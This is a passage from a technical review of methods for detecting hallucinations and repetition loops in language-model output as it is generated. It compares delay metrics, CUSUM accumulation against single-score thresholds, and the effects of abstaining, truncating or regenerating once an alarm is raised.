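A stricter threshold may not lower recall right away. In Itkin's results, this monitor's recall rose from 19% to 24% to 32% as the run length increased from 50 to 100 to 200. A stricter threshold would normally catch fewer errors, but Itkin counts a response as missed if the first alarm comes before the first hallucinated token, and a stricter threshold removes some of those early alarms. At loose settings, false alarms therefore cause part of the low recall.

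RAGTruth's base rate, the share of responses that contain a hallucination, is also higher than in many uses. If only 5% of responses contained a hallucination, and a monitor had 24% recall and interrupted 5% of the other responses, about one in five of its alarms would be correct. A developer can't calculate this from an AUC, or from recall and a false-alarm rate, without knowing the base rate in actual use.

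### What a delay averages over

The simplest measure of delay is the average over the hallucinations a monitor catches, but this favors monitors that catch only the easy ones. Suppose monitor A catches the 20 easiest of 100 hallucinations, each after 2 tokens. Monitor B catches those 20 just as fast and another 40 after 12 tokens each. A's average delay is 2 tokens and B's is 8.7, although B is never slower than A and catches three times as many hallucinations.

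Itkin's 11.5-token delay for the network is an average of this kind, over less than a quarter of the hallucinations. Itkin therefore also reports a censored delay, which counts each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response after the onset. With 80 tokens left each time, the censored delay would be 64 tokens for A and 37 for B, which correctly ranks B as the better monitor.

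By this measure, Itkin's detectors took 56 to 66 tokens at a run length of 100. Most of that delay comes from missed hallucinations, and it depends heavily on response length. One of Itkin's experimental detectors caught only 2% of hallucinations and scored 81 tokens, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would score about the same. That is effectively the worst possible score, and the trained detectors are about a fifth to a third of the way from it to a perfect score.

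Random alarms are a more demanding comparison. Suppose a hallucination is equally likely to begin at any token of a 160-token response, so an average of 80 tokens follow the onset, as in Itkin's data. Alarms placed at random on 1% of tokens would then catch 30% of hallucinations, with an average delay of 45 tokens among those caught and a censored delay of about 59. The network is much faster on the hallucinations it catches, but its recall and censored delay hardly differ from those of random alarms. This calculation is rough because real onsets and lengths vary. Itkin could make the comparison exact by placing random alarms in the RAGTruth responses themselves.

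A short delay also means little if the study doesn't report how often responses without hallucinations set off the alarm. The 1.2-token delay in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* comes with a token-level precision of 72% and recall of 68%. If 4.2% of tokens were hallucinated, as in RAGTruth, these rates would imply a false flag on about one in 86 faithful tokens, or more than one in a hallucination-free response of average length.

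Other studies measure how much of the response the monitor has read when it makes its decision. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for harmful content that read 18% of the tokens on average and matched detectors that read the whole response. This measures how much text the system avoids, but not whether the harm had already begun. The harmful responses in their data average about 416 words, and about a third of those words are labelled harmful and spread fairly evenly through the response. If the 18% applies to these responses, a reader would already have seen about 75 words, including about 25 harmful ones.

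Measuring delay as a fraction of the response is even less informative if the score hardly changes as the model writes. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a hidden-state hallucination detector on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to multi-step exam questions. The detector's AUC was only 4.9 percentage points higher on the whole answer than on the first 5%. The detector may be able to warn early, or it may mostly recognise hard questions, since its input also includes the question. The results can't distinguish these explanations without labels for where each hallucination starts.

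An alarm's timing can also be measured back from the end of the run. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, monitored agents whose runs were labelled only as successes or failures. They set each threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would raise an alarm. On three of four benchmarks, two older methods caught 81% to 100% of failed runs on average, but their alarms came when only 3% to 12% of the run was left, compared with 15% to 39% for the researchers' own monitor. Judging by recall alone would have favoured monitors whose warnings came too late to be of much use. Even the longer lead doesn't show whether the alarm came before the mistake, because the labels don't mark where the mistake happened.

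### Scoring alarms before and after the onset

De Negri and colleagues designed their evaluation protocol, PREWARN, to address these problems together. Whoever deploys the monitor chooses a limit on one kind of error, such as false alarms in at most 5% of sound responses. The researchers set the threshold to the lowest value that meets this limit on validation responses and keep it fixed for the test. They then compare the position of each alarm with the marked onset of the hallucination. They count an alarm before the onset as a warning and one after it as a detection.

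Their test case was the repetition loops described earlier, which run until the response reaches its maximum length. Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine, with at most 4,096 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where the loops began, and people checked its labels on every test response that had reached the maximum length. Between 3% and 9% of the main test responses contained a loop.

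The AUC was nearly useless for choosing a monitor. On Apertus, a linear probe had an AUC above 0.96 at every layer, but its warning coverage, the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that it flagged, was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. A rule that flags only the last token of a response that hits the length limit had an AUC of 0.999 on all three models, even though it always flags too late to give a warning.

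The researchers also altered the scores of real probes to isolate the effect of timing. One version shuffled the scores within each response, and another kept only the highest score. Both have the same AUC as the original, because the AUC here depends only on each response's highest score. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the first alarm came before the loop in about 95% of cases for the shuffled scores, compared with 1% to 2% for the others.

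De Negri and colleagues point to a similar problem in medicine. A widely studied hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUC of 0.87 over all its predictions but only 0.47 on those made before clinicians had begun to suspect the condition. The model may have been reacting partly to the clinicians' actions. A hallucination probe could likewise score well by reacting to a false claim the reader has already seen.

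The table shows when probes that read the model's unmodified hidden states first raised an alarm. Distances are medians, and percentages are the shares of first alarms that came before the loop.

| Model | 1% limit on false alarms | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 38 tokens after (43%) | 172 before (66%) | 253 before (75%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 250 after (18%) | 137 before (59%) | 368 before (72%) |
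| Mistral-7B | 300 after (8%) | 108 after (26%) | 57 after (38%) |

At the 5% limit, probes with low-rank adapters, each reading a layer chosen on validation responses, raised alarms a median of 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and 182 before it on Llama, but 44 tokens after it on Mistral. An adapted probe at another layer did better on Llama in the test, with a median of 236 tokens before the loop. The adapters more than doubled warning coverage on every model. They increased the share of first alarms that came early much less, because many of the added flags were in responses that already had an early flag.

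The choice of false-alarm limit matters as much as the choice of model. On Llama, the same probe gives more than a hundred tokens' warning at a 5% limit but is hundreds of tokens late at 1%. A study that reported only one limit could show the probe warning early or late, depending on which limit it used.

Random alarms are again the baseline. Flagging about one token in 10,000 at random was enough to interrupt 5% of healthy responses, which were much longer than RAGTruth's. On Apertus, 25% of random first alarms in looping responses came before the loop, compared with 66% for the probe. De Negri and colleagues conclude that none of their untrained baselines, such as rules that measure repetition in the text, warned much more often than random alarms.

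That conclusion depends on the denominator. The percentages cover only looping responses in which an alarm came, and random alarms came in only 32% of looping responses on Apertus. Random alarms gave early warning of 8% of all loops, compared with about 27% for a simple repetition rule and 66% for the probe. The probe is still clearly the best, but the repetition rule looks considerably better than chance. Averaging only over caught cases can distort early-warning rates as well as delays.

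A fixed threshold did not give the same false-alarm rate on new kinds of prompts. On programming and medical prompts held out of training, thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate interrupted fewer than 1% of healthy responses. On these prompts, the median first alarm from unadapted probes came after the loop had begun in all three models. The loss of warning may be due partly to thresholds that had become too strict and partly to a weaker signal.

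Rare failures also keep the share of correct alarms low in loop detection. On Apertus, the probe caught every loop in the main test and raised false alarms in 5.6% of healthy responses. Only 3.2% of responses contained a loop, so 37% of the responses the probe interrupted would have looped.

### From loops to false claims

The protocol should work for hallucinations, and De Negri and colleagues suggest hallucinated names and dates as a possible next use, but their results may not carry over. A loop continues until the response reaches its maximum length, so a monitor that misses the start has many more chances to catch it, whereas a false date may be over in one token. The 256-token warning window is also twice the length of an average RAGTruth response, so a typical lead of 137 tokens would be impossible in a response of that length.

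Onset labels can also be less precise for loops than for false claims. On Llama and Mistral, 97% of the onsets marked by Claude lay within 64 tokens of the human reviewer's. That is precise enough when the alarm comes 150 tokens early, but 64 tokens is about the length of six hallucinations in RAGTruth. A study of false claims would need onsets accurate to a token or two to compare delays of ten tokens.

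Some of the early warning on Apertus and Llama may come from response length, and the probes flagged more tokens in healthy responses as these grew longer. But a false date can appear in the second sentence, where length gives no warning. Mistral also suggests that some models may give no usable signal before the failure, even when the failure is easy to detect once it has started.

A response has one loop, but about half of the hallucinated RAGTruth responses that Snel and Oh studied contained a second, separate hallucination. An alarm between the two is late for the first and early for the second. If every alarm before an error counted as a success, the random alarms in the 160-token example would be credited with catching 80% of flawed responses instead of 30%. An evaluation that credits early alarms therefore has to show that they are more common in flawed responses than in sound responses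 of the same length.

For long factual answers, the false-alarm limit needs a different unit. In the earlier example with 30 facts, only 40% of answers were free of errors, and if each fact had a 90% chance of being correct, only 4% would be. A limit on how many error-free answers are interrupted would then be measured on a small and unusual group. Counting false alarms per correct fact, or per 1,000 tokens of correct text, would use far more of the data. Counting them this way would also suit a system that highlights doubtful claims better than one that stops at the first alarm.

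## Whether accumulating evidence beats a threshold on a single score

A monitor can react to the latest score alone, or it can add up scores until the total reaches a threshold. The change-detection view supports adding up, and E-valuator also uses the whole sequence of scores so far. The calibrated threshold of Schirmer and colleagues and the value rule of Davidov and colleagues both stop a response the first time a single score crosses a threshold. Adding up takes more work because the developer has to estimate how scores behave in both sound and failing text, so it is worthwhile only if it catches more errors or catches them sooner.

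### When adding up should help

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their average rises by a fixed amount when a hallucination starts, and each token's score is independent of the others. The table compares a threshold on single scores with a CUSUM tuned to that rise. Both raise a false alarm about once in 930 faithful tokens. The last two columns show the average number of hallucinated tokens up to and including the one that sets off the alarm.

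| Rise in the average score | AUC per token | Single threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.76 | 52 tokens | 10 tokens |
| 1.8 standard deviations | 0.90 | 10 tokens | 4 tokens |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.98 | 2.1 tokens | 1.8 tokens |

With the weakest signal, the single threshold must be about three standard deviations above the average score for faithful tokens, and only 2% of hallucinated tokens score that high. The CUSUM can also use the scores of the other 98%. With the strongest signal, nearly half of hallucinated tokens cross the single threshold, so accumulating evidence can add little.

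The table also assumes that the hallucination lasts until the alarm. Suppose instead that the score rises by three standard deviations at the first false token and then drops back, roughly as Snel and Oh found for entropy. The single threshold catches 47% of such errors. The CUSUM from the first row subtracts 0.5 from each score, adds up the results, and raises the alarm when the total reaches 5. If its total is zero before the false token, it raises the alarm at that token less than 1% of the time.

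Accumulating evidence should therefore help when the evidence is weak, lasts for many tokens and includes new information at each one, though text may not meet all three conditions.

### Itkin's five detectors

Itkin compared five detectors on the RAGTruth test set, all of which used the same 33 features and no hidden states. One was the CUSUM based on bell curves, which took about 41 tokens. Two others scored each token separately and applied a threshold, one to a linear score (logistic regression) and the other to a nonlinear score from 500 small decision trees. The last two used the recurrent network described earlier, one applying a threshold to its output and the other summing its log-odds in a CUSUM.

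The table shows each detector's average delay in tokens at three run lengths to a false alarm. The average covers only the hallucinations that the detector caught, and recall is in brackets.

| Detector | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score, threshold | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear score, threshold | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
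| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |

At a run length of 100, the recurrent CUSUM detects hallucinations 19.3 tokens sooner than the linear threshold. Itkin split this difference into three steps. Replacing the linear score with the nonlinear one cut the delay by 12.9 tokens (95% interval 8.8 to 17.0). Summing the nonlinear score in a CUSUM cut it by another 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1), to 13.4 tokens. Replacing the decision trees with the recurrent network, which can use the context of earlier tokens, cut it by a further 1.9, but the interval for that step includes zero (−1.0 to 4.7).

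Two-thirds of the gain thus came from a better score and about a quarter from accumulation. When Itkin retrained the detectors from five random starting points, accumulation still saved an average of 3.4 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Adding a CUSUM to the linear score also saved 4.5 tokens, so the benefit did not depend on the quality of the score.

The two detectors labelled "threshold" in the middle of this comparison judge each token separately, but their features still include information from earlier tokens. Many of the 33 features are running averages or totals, and the entailment features cover whole sentences. A CUSUM might save more than 4.5 tokens if the features described only the current token.

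Itkin also trained the recurrent network on responses with their tokens in random order. Detection with a CUSUM then took 15.6 tokens instead of 11.5, so the network learns something from token order. But decision trees, which don't learn about order, came close to the full network when combined with a CUSUM, taking 13.4 tokens.

### The fastest detector caught the fewest

These delays cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught, and the detectors caught different shares. At a run length of 100, the nonlinear threshold caught 40% and the recurrent CUSUM 24%. If the nonlinear threshold caught everything the CUSUM did, at the same tokens, plus another 16% of all hallucinations after an average of 27.5 tokens, its average delay would be the 17.9 tokens that Itkin measured. The CUSUM may therefore not have been faster than the nonlinear threshold on any single hallucination.

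The censored delay, which also counts misses, was 56 to 66 tokens across the trained detectors. If 80 tokens remain after each missed onset, which is about the average in Itkin's data, the delay is about 55 tokens for the nonlinear threshold, 64 for the recurrent CUSUM and 65 for the linear threshold. By that rough estimate, the nonlinear threshold, which does not explicitly accumulate evidence, has the shortest delay.

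But the recall of 24% may be unusually low. In another experiment, Itkin retrained the network five times and stopped each training run where the censored delay was shortest on held-out data. Average recall at the same run length was 34%, and the censored delay was 55 tokens, about the same as the estimate for the nonlinear threshold. The choice of training run seems to matter as much here as the choice of rule.

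The two versions of the recurrent network give the cleanest comparison because both start from the same output. At run lengths of 50 and 100, adding the explicit sum made the detector about two tokens faster but lowered recall by six or seven percentage points. At 200, it made the detector slightly faster and raised recall. The network already has a memory, though, so this comparison only tests the effect of adding a second one.

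### What correlated scores do to a sum

A new score helps a CUSUM only to the extent that the earlier scores didn't already predict it. On faithful text, neighbouring outputs of Itkin's network had a correlation of 0.94. If the correlation falls off geometrically with distance, averaging 11 consecutive outputs, about the length of a typical hallucination in RAGTruth, reduces the standard deviation by only 10%, compared with 70% if the outputs were independent.

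This is one reason the network's delay was about twice what its information rate predicted. That rate was 0.78 nats per token, and the features contain an estimated 3.5, which is 4.5 times as much. Itkin attributes a factor of about 4 to compressing 33 features into a single score, and only about 1.1 to the way the CUSUM uses that score. By this estimate, a better rule for adding up the same scores could shorten the predicted delay by about a tenth at most.

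The factor of 1.1 comes from a formula that treats the scores as independent, so a rule that models their correlation might achieve a larger gain. Itkin did not test such a rule, which would add only the new evidence in each score, as the conditional version of the CUSUM does for dependent data.

Itkin tested rules that accumulate more than one number. The recurrent network's final layer has 64 numbers, and a CUSUM on the best linear combination of them took 12.7 tokens to detect the change, no better than the network's own output. A rule that estimated the direction of the change from the most recent tokens took 18.1 tokens, because tracking 64 noisy numbers at once requires a much higher alarm threshold.

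One variant did improve recall. It accumulated evidence that the features had become more variable or that the way they varied together had changed, rather than that their averages had shifted. At a run length of 100, its recall was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of the nonlinear threshold (95% interval 3 to 10), with a similar delay. The gain appeared only in text from the open models, and Itkin calls it modest.

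### One calibrated threshold against E-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues ran the other direct comparison on step-by-step solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to grade mathematical steps, estimated the probability that each step was correct, and OpenAI's o3-mini checked the final answers. All the monitors used the same probabilities and calibration data.

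Two monitors raised the alarm at the first grade below a fixed threshold. One calibrated this threshold on average, and the other calibrated it with high probability. The other two monitors were versions of E-valuator. One used a calibrated threshold, and the exact version used the 1/α threshold.

Over ten runs, the exact version exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings. The other three monitors stayed within their limits on both models.

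The exact version had the highest recall at strict limits, but it did so by exceeding them. The calibrated E-valuator and the stricter fixed threshold, which offer the same kind of guarantee, had about the same recall. The fixed threshold that was calibrated on average caught more than the stricter one, as expected from its weaker guarantee.

The rules differed most in timing. When the fixed thresholds caught a wrong solution, they did so about halfway through, while both versions of E-valuator flagged wrong solutions much later. This is probably because a density ratio starts near 1 and needs several informative scores to reach a high threshold, whereas a single very bad score is enough to trigger a fixed threshold. The timing measure also excludes wrong solutions that a rule missed, which could also explain the gap, but this explanation is less convincing for the two monitors whose recall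 was about the same.

Schirmer and colleagues measured the delay as a fraction of the solution, but nobody marked where the mistakes were, so an alarm at the halfway point could come before, at or well after the mistake.

### Why the E-valuator study found the opposite

Sadhuka and colleagues also compared E-valuator with a calibrated threshold on the raw score, and E-valuator did better. On MATH, E-valuator cut off failing solutions earlier, and it used 84% of the tokens to reach an accuracy for which the calibrated threshold needed more than 98%.

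The studies may disagree because their scores differ in quality, since accumulating evidence should help most when single scores are weak. In Sadhuka and colleagues' study, E-valuator caught 78% of failures on HotpotQA at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. With Schirmer and colleagues' step-grader, recall on Mistral's solutions was above 90% at a similar false-alarm rate. The tasks differ, but these results suggest that the step-grader's scores were stronger, so a single score was often enough to detect a failure.

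Schirmer and colleagues' tests on harmful content show a similar pattern. For FineHarm, a set of single responses, they used a model trained on that kind of data to detect harm token by token. Recall was close to 100%, and was highest with the fixed thresholds. For conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, they used the general-purpose safety model Llama Guard. Recall stayed below 80%, and the calibrated E-valuator did best. The fixed thresholds still detected harm earlier on both sets.

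Another result counts against this explanation. When Schirmer and colleagues scored each step by the log-probability Mistral gave its least probable token, instead of using the step-grader, recall at the same false-alarm level fell to around 50% for both the fixed thresholds and E-valuator. If accumulation reliably made up for weak scores, E-valuator's recall should have fallen less. Measures based on the model's full list of candidate tokens did no better than the log-probability of the chosen token.

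The two studies also measured speed differently. Sadhuka and colleagues averaged the number of steps over failing solutions, while Schirmer and colleagues averaged the fraction of the output read before a correct alarm. If Sadhuka and colleagues counted a missed failure at its full length, a monitor that catches more failures would have a lower average even if its alarms came no earlier.

E-valuator's advantage may come entirely from adjusting for the step rather than from accumulating evidence. It fits a separate regression at each step, which could treat the same score differently at step 2 and step 9 without using the earlier scores. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed threshold ignores any such dependence on the step, and suggest a separate threshold for each step. Comparing E-valuator with per-step thresholds would show how much the earlier scores contribute.

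### Adding up the wrong score

No accumulation rule can detect mistakes from a score that does not rise when the model makes them. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* gives the example of a score equal to the log-probability of the chosen token plus the entropy at that point. This score measures whether the choice was more or less surprising than the model's own probabilities implied. If the model samples from those probabilities, the score averages exactly zero, regardless of which answer is correct.

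Suppose that in the Forth Bridge response the model gives the false "96" a probability of 0.97 and the correct "90" a probability of 0.03. The entropy is 0.135 nats. Writing "96" adds −0.030 + 0.135, or about 0.10, to the sum, and writing "90" adds −3.51 + 0.135, or about −3.37. The sum therefore changes much more when the model happens to write the correct date than when it confidently writes the wrong one.

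On artificial token streams, a monitor based on this sum raised the alarm on 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of those containing confident repetition. The paper replaces it with a CUSUM of a score that combines uncertainty and repetition. At first, that monitor raised the alarm on 93% to 95% of all solutions when a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 100 school mathematics problems. It subtracted 0.15 from each score, but healthy solutions scored 0.23 on average, so the sum rose even when nothing was wrong.

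Raising the subtracted amount to 0.41 made the alarms selective, but about 20% of sound solutions still triggered one, compared with the intended 5%. The score depends heavily on earlier tokens, and the e-process guarantee does not cover a sum that resets to zero. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* also states that its rule has no proven e-process guarantee.

### Networks that read the whole sequence

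A recurrent network can learn how to combine scores over time. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained one on the log-probabilities of 20 candidate tokens at each position. They tested it on ten groups of tasks, from summarisation to mathematics, and measured F1 averaged over hallucinated and sound responses. With log-probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, the network scored 0.67, while the best detector that used only summary statistics of the whole response scored 0.43.

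Response length does not seem to explain the result, since length alone predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the network. But the 0.67 comes from a network that reads the response in both directions. A version that reads only forwards, as a live monitor must, scored 0.60. The difference suggests that some hallucinations are easier to recognise once the text after them is available.

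The gain over summary statistics shows that the pattern within a response matters, but it doesn't show that accumulating evidence beats thresholding, because the comparison did not include a threshold on the worst single token. The network also scores a response using the 15% of tokens where its internal activity is strongest, so it may work more by finding short bursts than by accumulating weak evidence. On code, averaging the entropy among the candidates the model did not choose scored 0.67, compared with 0.48 for the network.

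Shapiro and colleagues judged only finished responses and left detection during generation to future work, so they report no detection delays. Their detector also has to be retrained for each model. The version trained on Llama fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when applied to log-probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B.

### A CUSUM on hidden states, for loops

The closest existing test of accumulating evidence from hidden states concerns reasoning loops. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 700 problems, such as long calculations and logical paradoxes, that often make reasoning models repeat themselves. Duan, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish looping from normal text using the last layer's hidden states, averaged over each sentence. The probe was more than 99% accurate on the two models they examined closely.

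To predict a loop before it began, they summed the probe's scores in a CUSUM and raised the alarm only if the sum stayed above its threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight open models, this caught 64% to 76% of loops 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) in advance. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of responses without loops.

Without the requirement that the score stay above the threshold, the monitor caught 72% to 86% of loops but raised false alarms on 40% to 62% of normal responses. Waiting removed many of these false alarms and shortened the warning by only two to six sentences. That delay is acceptable when the warning comes forty sentences early, but it is too long to catch a false date before it is written.

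The way Duan and colleagues set up the sum may cause some of the false alarms. They subtract the average score of normal reasoning, so the amounts added on normal text average zero, but that average should be negative for a CUSUM. When it is zero, a sum that cannot fall below zero tends to grow with the square root of the number of sentences, so it typically gets twice as high in a response four times as long. Longer sound responses are therefore more likely to set off a false alarm than shorter ones.

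Duan and colleagues did not test a plain threshold on the same probe. De Negri and colleagues got early warnings of loops from plain thresholds on two of their three models, so early warning is possible without a CUSUM. This doesn't show that thresholds are better, because the two studies used different models, prompts and definitions of a loop.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared a CUSUM with a single-score threshold for detecting false statements from hidden states. It is hard to predict whether the CUSUM would help. Hidden states may give a stronger score, which would leave less to gain from accumulating evidence. But a lasting signal, which *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* assumes for long reasoning, would favour the CUSUM.

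The experiment would save one trained probe's score for every token and apply all the rules to those same scores. Part of the text could come from RAGTruth, since researchers can recover the hidden states by running its responses through the open models that generated them. The rest could be long factual answers with precisely marked errors.

The comparison would include a single threshold, a threshold that varies with position in the response, a requirement of several high scores in a row, an ordinary CUSUM, and a CUSUM that counts only the new evidence in each score. Including the threshold that varies with position would separate the benefit of remembering earlier scores from the benefit of knowing how far the response has got. Every rule would have to meet the same limit on the share of sound responses it interrupts, such as 5% and then 1%.

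To avoid the problem with Itkin's averages, the researchers would report the share of all hallucinations, including missed ones, that each rule catches within zero, one, two, five and ten tokens of the onset. A rule that is faster only because it misses the hard cases would then have no advantage. Separate results for short and long false claims would show how long a claim has to last before accumulating evidence works better than a threshold on a single score.

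A fair comparison would also include probes trained with and without Obeso and colleagues' reward for a single high score per item, since that reward favours a threshold on a single score.

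## What stopping, abstaining or regenerating achieves

Even when a monitor raises every alarm at the right moment, the user can end up worse off, depending on what the system does next. The system can refuse to answer, stop and keep what it has written so far, or go back and rewrite the passage. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on short factual questions and mathematics.

### Refusing to answer

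Obeso and colleagues tested refusal on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe gave any token a score above 0.5. On Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the answered questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The table shows these measures as answers per 100 questions for all five models.

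| Model | Correct, no monitor | Wrong, no monitor | Correct, with monitor | Wrong, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 54.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 24.0 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 8.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 | 75.0 | 1.3 | 9.9 |

The monitor removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers on every model. Obeso and colleagues say it also removed about half of the correct answers, and they call the method impractical for that reason. The loss of correct answers was larger on Gemma and Qwen, at about 61% and 71%.

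Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On Llama-3.3-70B, the monitor prevented 45.4 wrong answers but also lost 11.6 correct ones. It is therefore better than no monitor if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. But if a wrong answer does even slightly more harm than a correct one does good, refusing every question would be better, because the monitored system gives about as many wrong answers as correct ones. A lower threshold would suit that case, since accuracy kept rising as the system answered fewer questions.

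The probe did better than refusing the same number of answers at random, which would have left 5.3 correct and 13.8 wrong. The test doesn't show whether a simpler signal, such as entropy, would have done as well. It is also weak evidence about the benefit of raising the alarm early, because SimpleQA answers are so short that the system could check them after the last token with hardly any delay.

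### Abandoning a solution partway through

An early alarm can save more tokens when solutions are longer. Davidov and colleagues tested their value rule with Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The baselines decided only once whether to abstain, either before the first token or after a fixed number of tokens (20 on GSM8K and 100 on OlympiadBench). They used a probe, the model's own answer to whether it could solve the problem, or a version of the model trained to abstain.

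On OlympiadBench, when each method abstained on 90% of the problems, Phi-3 got 64% of its remaining answers right with the value rule, compared with 34% with the best baseline. Qwen got 91% right, compared with 75%. For every hundred problems, the value rule gives 6.4 correct solutions and 3.6 wrong ones with Phi-3, and 9.1 correct and 0.9 wrong with Qwen. Without a monitor, Phi-3 solves 16 of the hundred and Qwen solves 43.

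More than a third of the Qwen solutions that the rule stopped would therefore have been correct. Any rule that let the model answer only ten problems would have caused most of that loss, because it could have kept at most ten of the 43 correct solutions. For Qwen, abstaining this often is worthwhile only if a wrong solution does at least 60% as much harm as a correct one does good. For Phi-3, which is usually wrong, the threshold is 12%.

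On GSM8K, the models solved 87% and 88% of the problems without a monitor. Abstaining on 10% of the problems raised accuracy on the rest to 92%. That is better than stopping solutions at random, but about half of the stopped solutions would have been correct.

Davidov and colleagues regard abstention rates of 60% to 80% as natural for a system that passes the remaining problems to a stronger model or a person. The small model helps such a system only if it is accurate enough on the problems it keeps. If the stronger model would solve more than 64% of the ten problems in a hundred that Phi-3 answers, sending all hundred to the stronger model would be more accurate, and the monitor would save only ten calls to it.

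The rule also saves tokens, though fewer than the probe that decides whether to abstain before the first token. At a 10% abstention rate, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as that probe, and at 90% it saved 92% to 95% as many. If the stopped solutions were of average length, the rule would save roughly 83% to 86% of all tokens at the 90% rate. On average, it stopped within the first 15% of the solution at the 90% rate and before the halfway point at the 10% rate.

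The comparison leaves out a probe applied to the finished solution. Such a probe would save no tokens, but it might keep more of the correct answers, because its input would include any recovery from a bad start. Without it, the experiments show that checking throughout works better than checking once at an early position, but they don't show how much stopping early reduces accuracy.

### Showing only the text before the alarm

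Withholding a long answer because of one false claim is wasteful. A system can instead stop and leave the user with the text before the alarm. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a monitor designed to work on models it was not trained on. The monitor reads attention maps, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Across six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each left out of training when it was tested, the monitor's average AUC on RAGTruth's tasks was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities.

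A hidden-state probe was close to chance in the same test. Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied the probe directly to another model's hidden states, where the same position in the vector can represent something different. The probes of Obeso and colleagues transferred between models because each probe used the hidden states of its own model as that model processed the other models' text.

In one example, Llama-2-13B answered questions from supplied passages. When the system showed 90% of the text on average, the hallucinated share of that text fell by more than 43%, leaving more than half of the original rate. The system showed 73% of the responses in full. The other 27% were cut off and must have lost about 37% of their text on average.

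This example is one of the monitor's best cases. Averaged over all levels of coverage, about 1.7% of the displayed text was hallucinated, compared with 7.1% when stopping was based on token probabilities. Across all 18 combinations of model and task, the averages were 8.9% for the monitor and 12.3% for token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-3B's descriptions of businesses, both methods averaged 19.8%. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not compare the monitor with cutting responses at random points, which would also lower the rate if hallucinations are more common towards the end of a response.

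The monitor scored windows of eight tokens, which is longer than many hallucinations. To avoid displaying a flagged window, the system would have to hold back each window until the monitor had scored it.

### Going back and trying again

Regenerating could give the user a complete answer instead of a shorter one or none. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri and colleagues tested regeneration on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with weights compressed to four bits. Their monitor scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens for uncertainty and repetition, without using hidden states. It compares each window with reference windows from the same part of a solution and adds up the evidence much as a CUSUM does.

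After an alarm, the system goes back to 64 tokens before the most recent reset. It deletes everything after that point and restores the model's stored computations to match. The model then continues with a penalty on repetition and a ban on the suspect phrases. The system allows at most three such attempts.

On 500 problems from MATH, each solved three times, accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40% (95% interval for the gain 0.47 to 2.80 percentage points). The system intervened in 339 of the 1,500 solutions. It turned 53 wrong answers into correct ones and 28 correct answers into wrong ones, so more than three-quarters of the interventions did not change whether the answer was right. The number of solutions that hit the length limit rose from 2 to 18. The system used 5.14% more tokens, including the deleted ones.

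As a control, the system intervened at random, with positions and rollback lengths drawn from the monitor's behaviour on separate problems. Accuracy was 54.60%, slightly below the model's ordinary result. The comparison isn't exact, because the control intervened in only 9.4% of solutions and the monitor in 22.6%. But random interventions did not improve accuracy on average, so more of them would be unlikely to produce the monitor's gain.

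The evidence for the CUSUM itself is weaker. In one run over the 500 problems, the monitor reached 56.2% both with and without the reset, and the version without the reset intervened less often and used fewer tokens. A monitor that checked only for repetition reached 56.0%. One percentage point is five problems, so these small differences mean little.

How the system repaired a solution made more difference. With 107 solutions interrupted each time, accuracy ranged from 52.2% to 56.8% across repair methods. The best method always went back 1,024 tokens. The worst went back and added only a repetition penalty, and it was less accurate than using no monitor. Deleting the text and letting the model continue as before gave 54.0%, below the 55.2% without a monitor in that run.

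A much simpler method, taking the most common answer from five attempts at each problem, raised accuracy far more, to 70.0%. The controller used about a fifth as many tokens as this vote, and it is the better choice when few extra tokens are available. Its extra tokens would be enough for five-way voting on only about 1.3% of the problems, which would raise overall accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points if the system chose the problems at random. Voting is better when there are enough tokens to use it on every problem.

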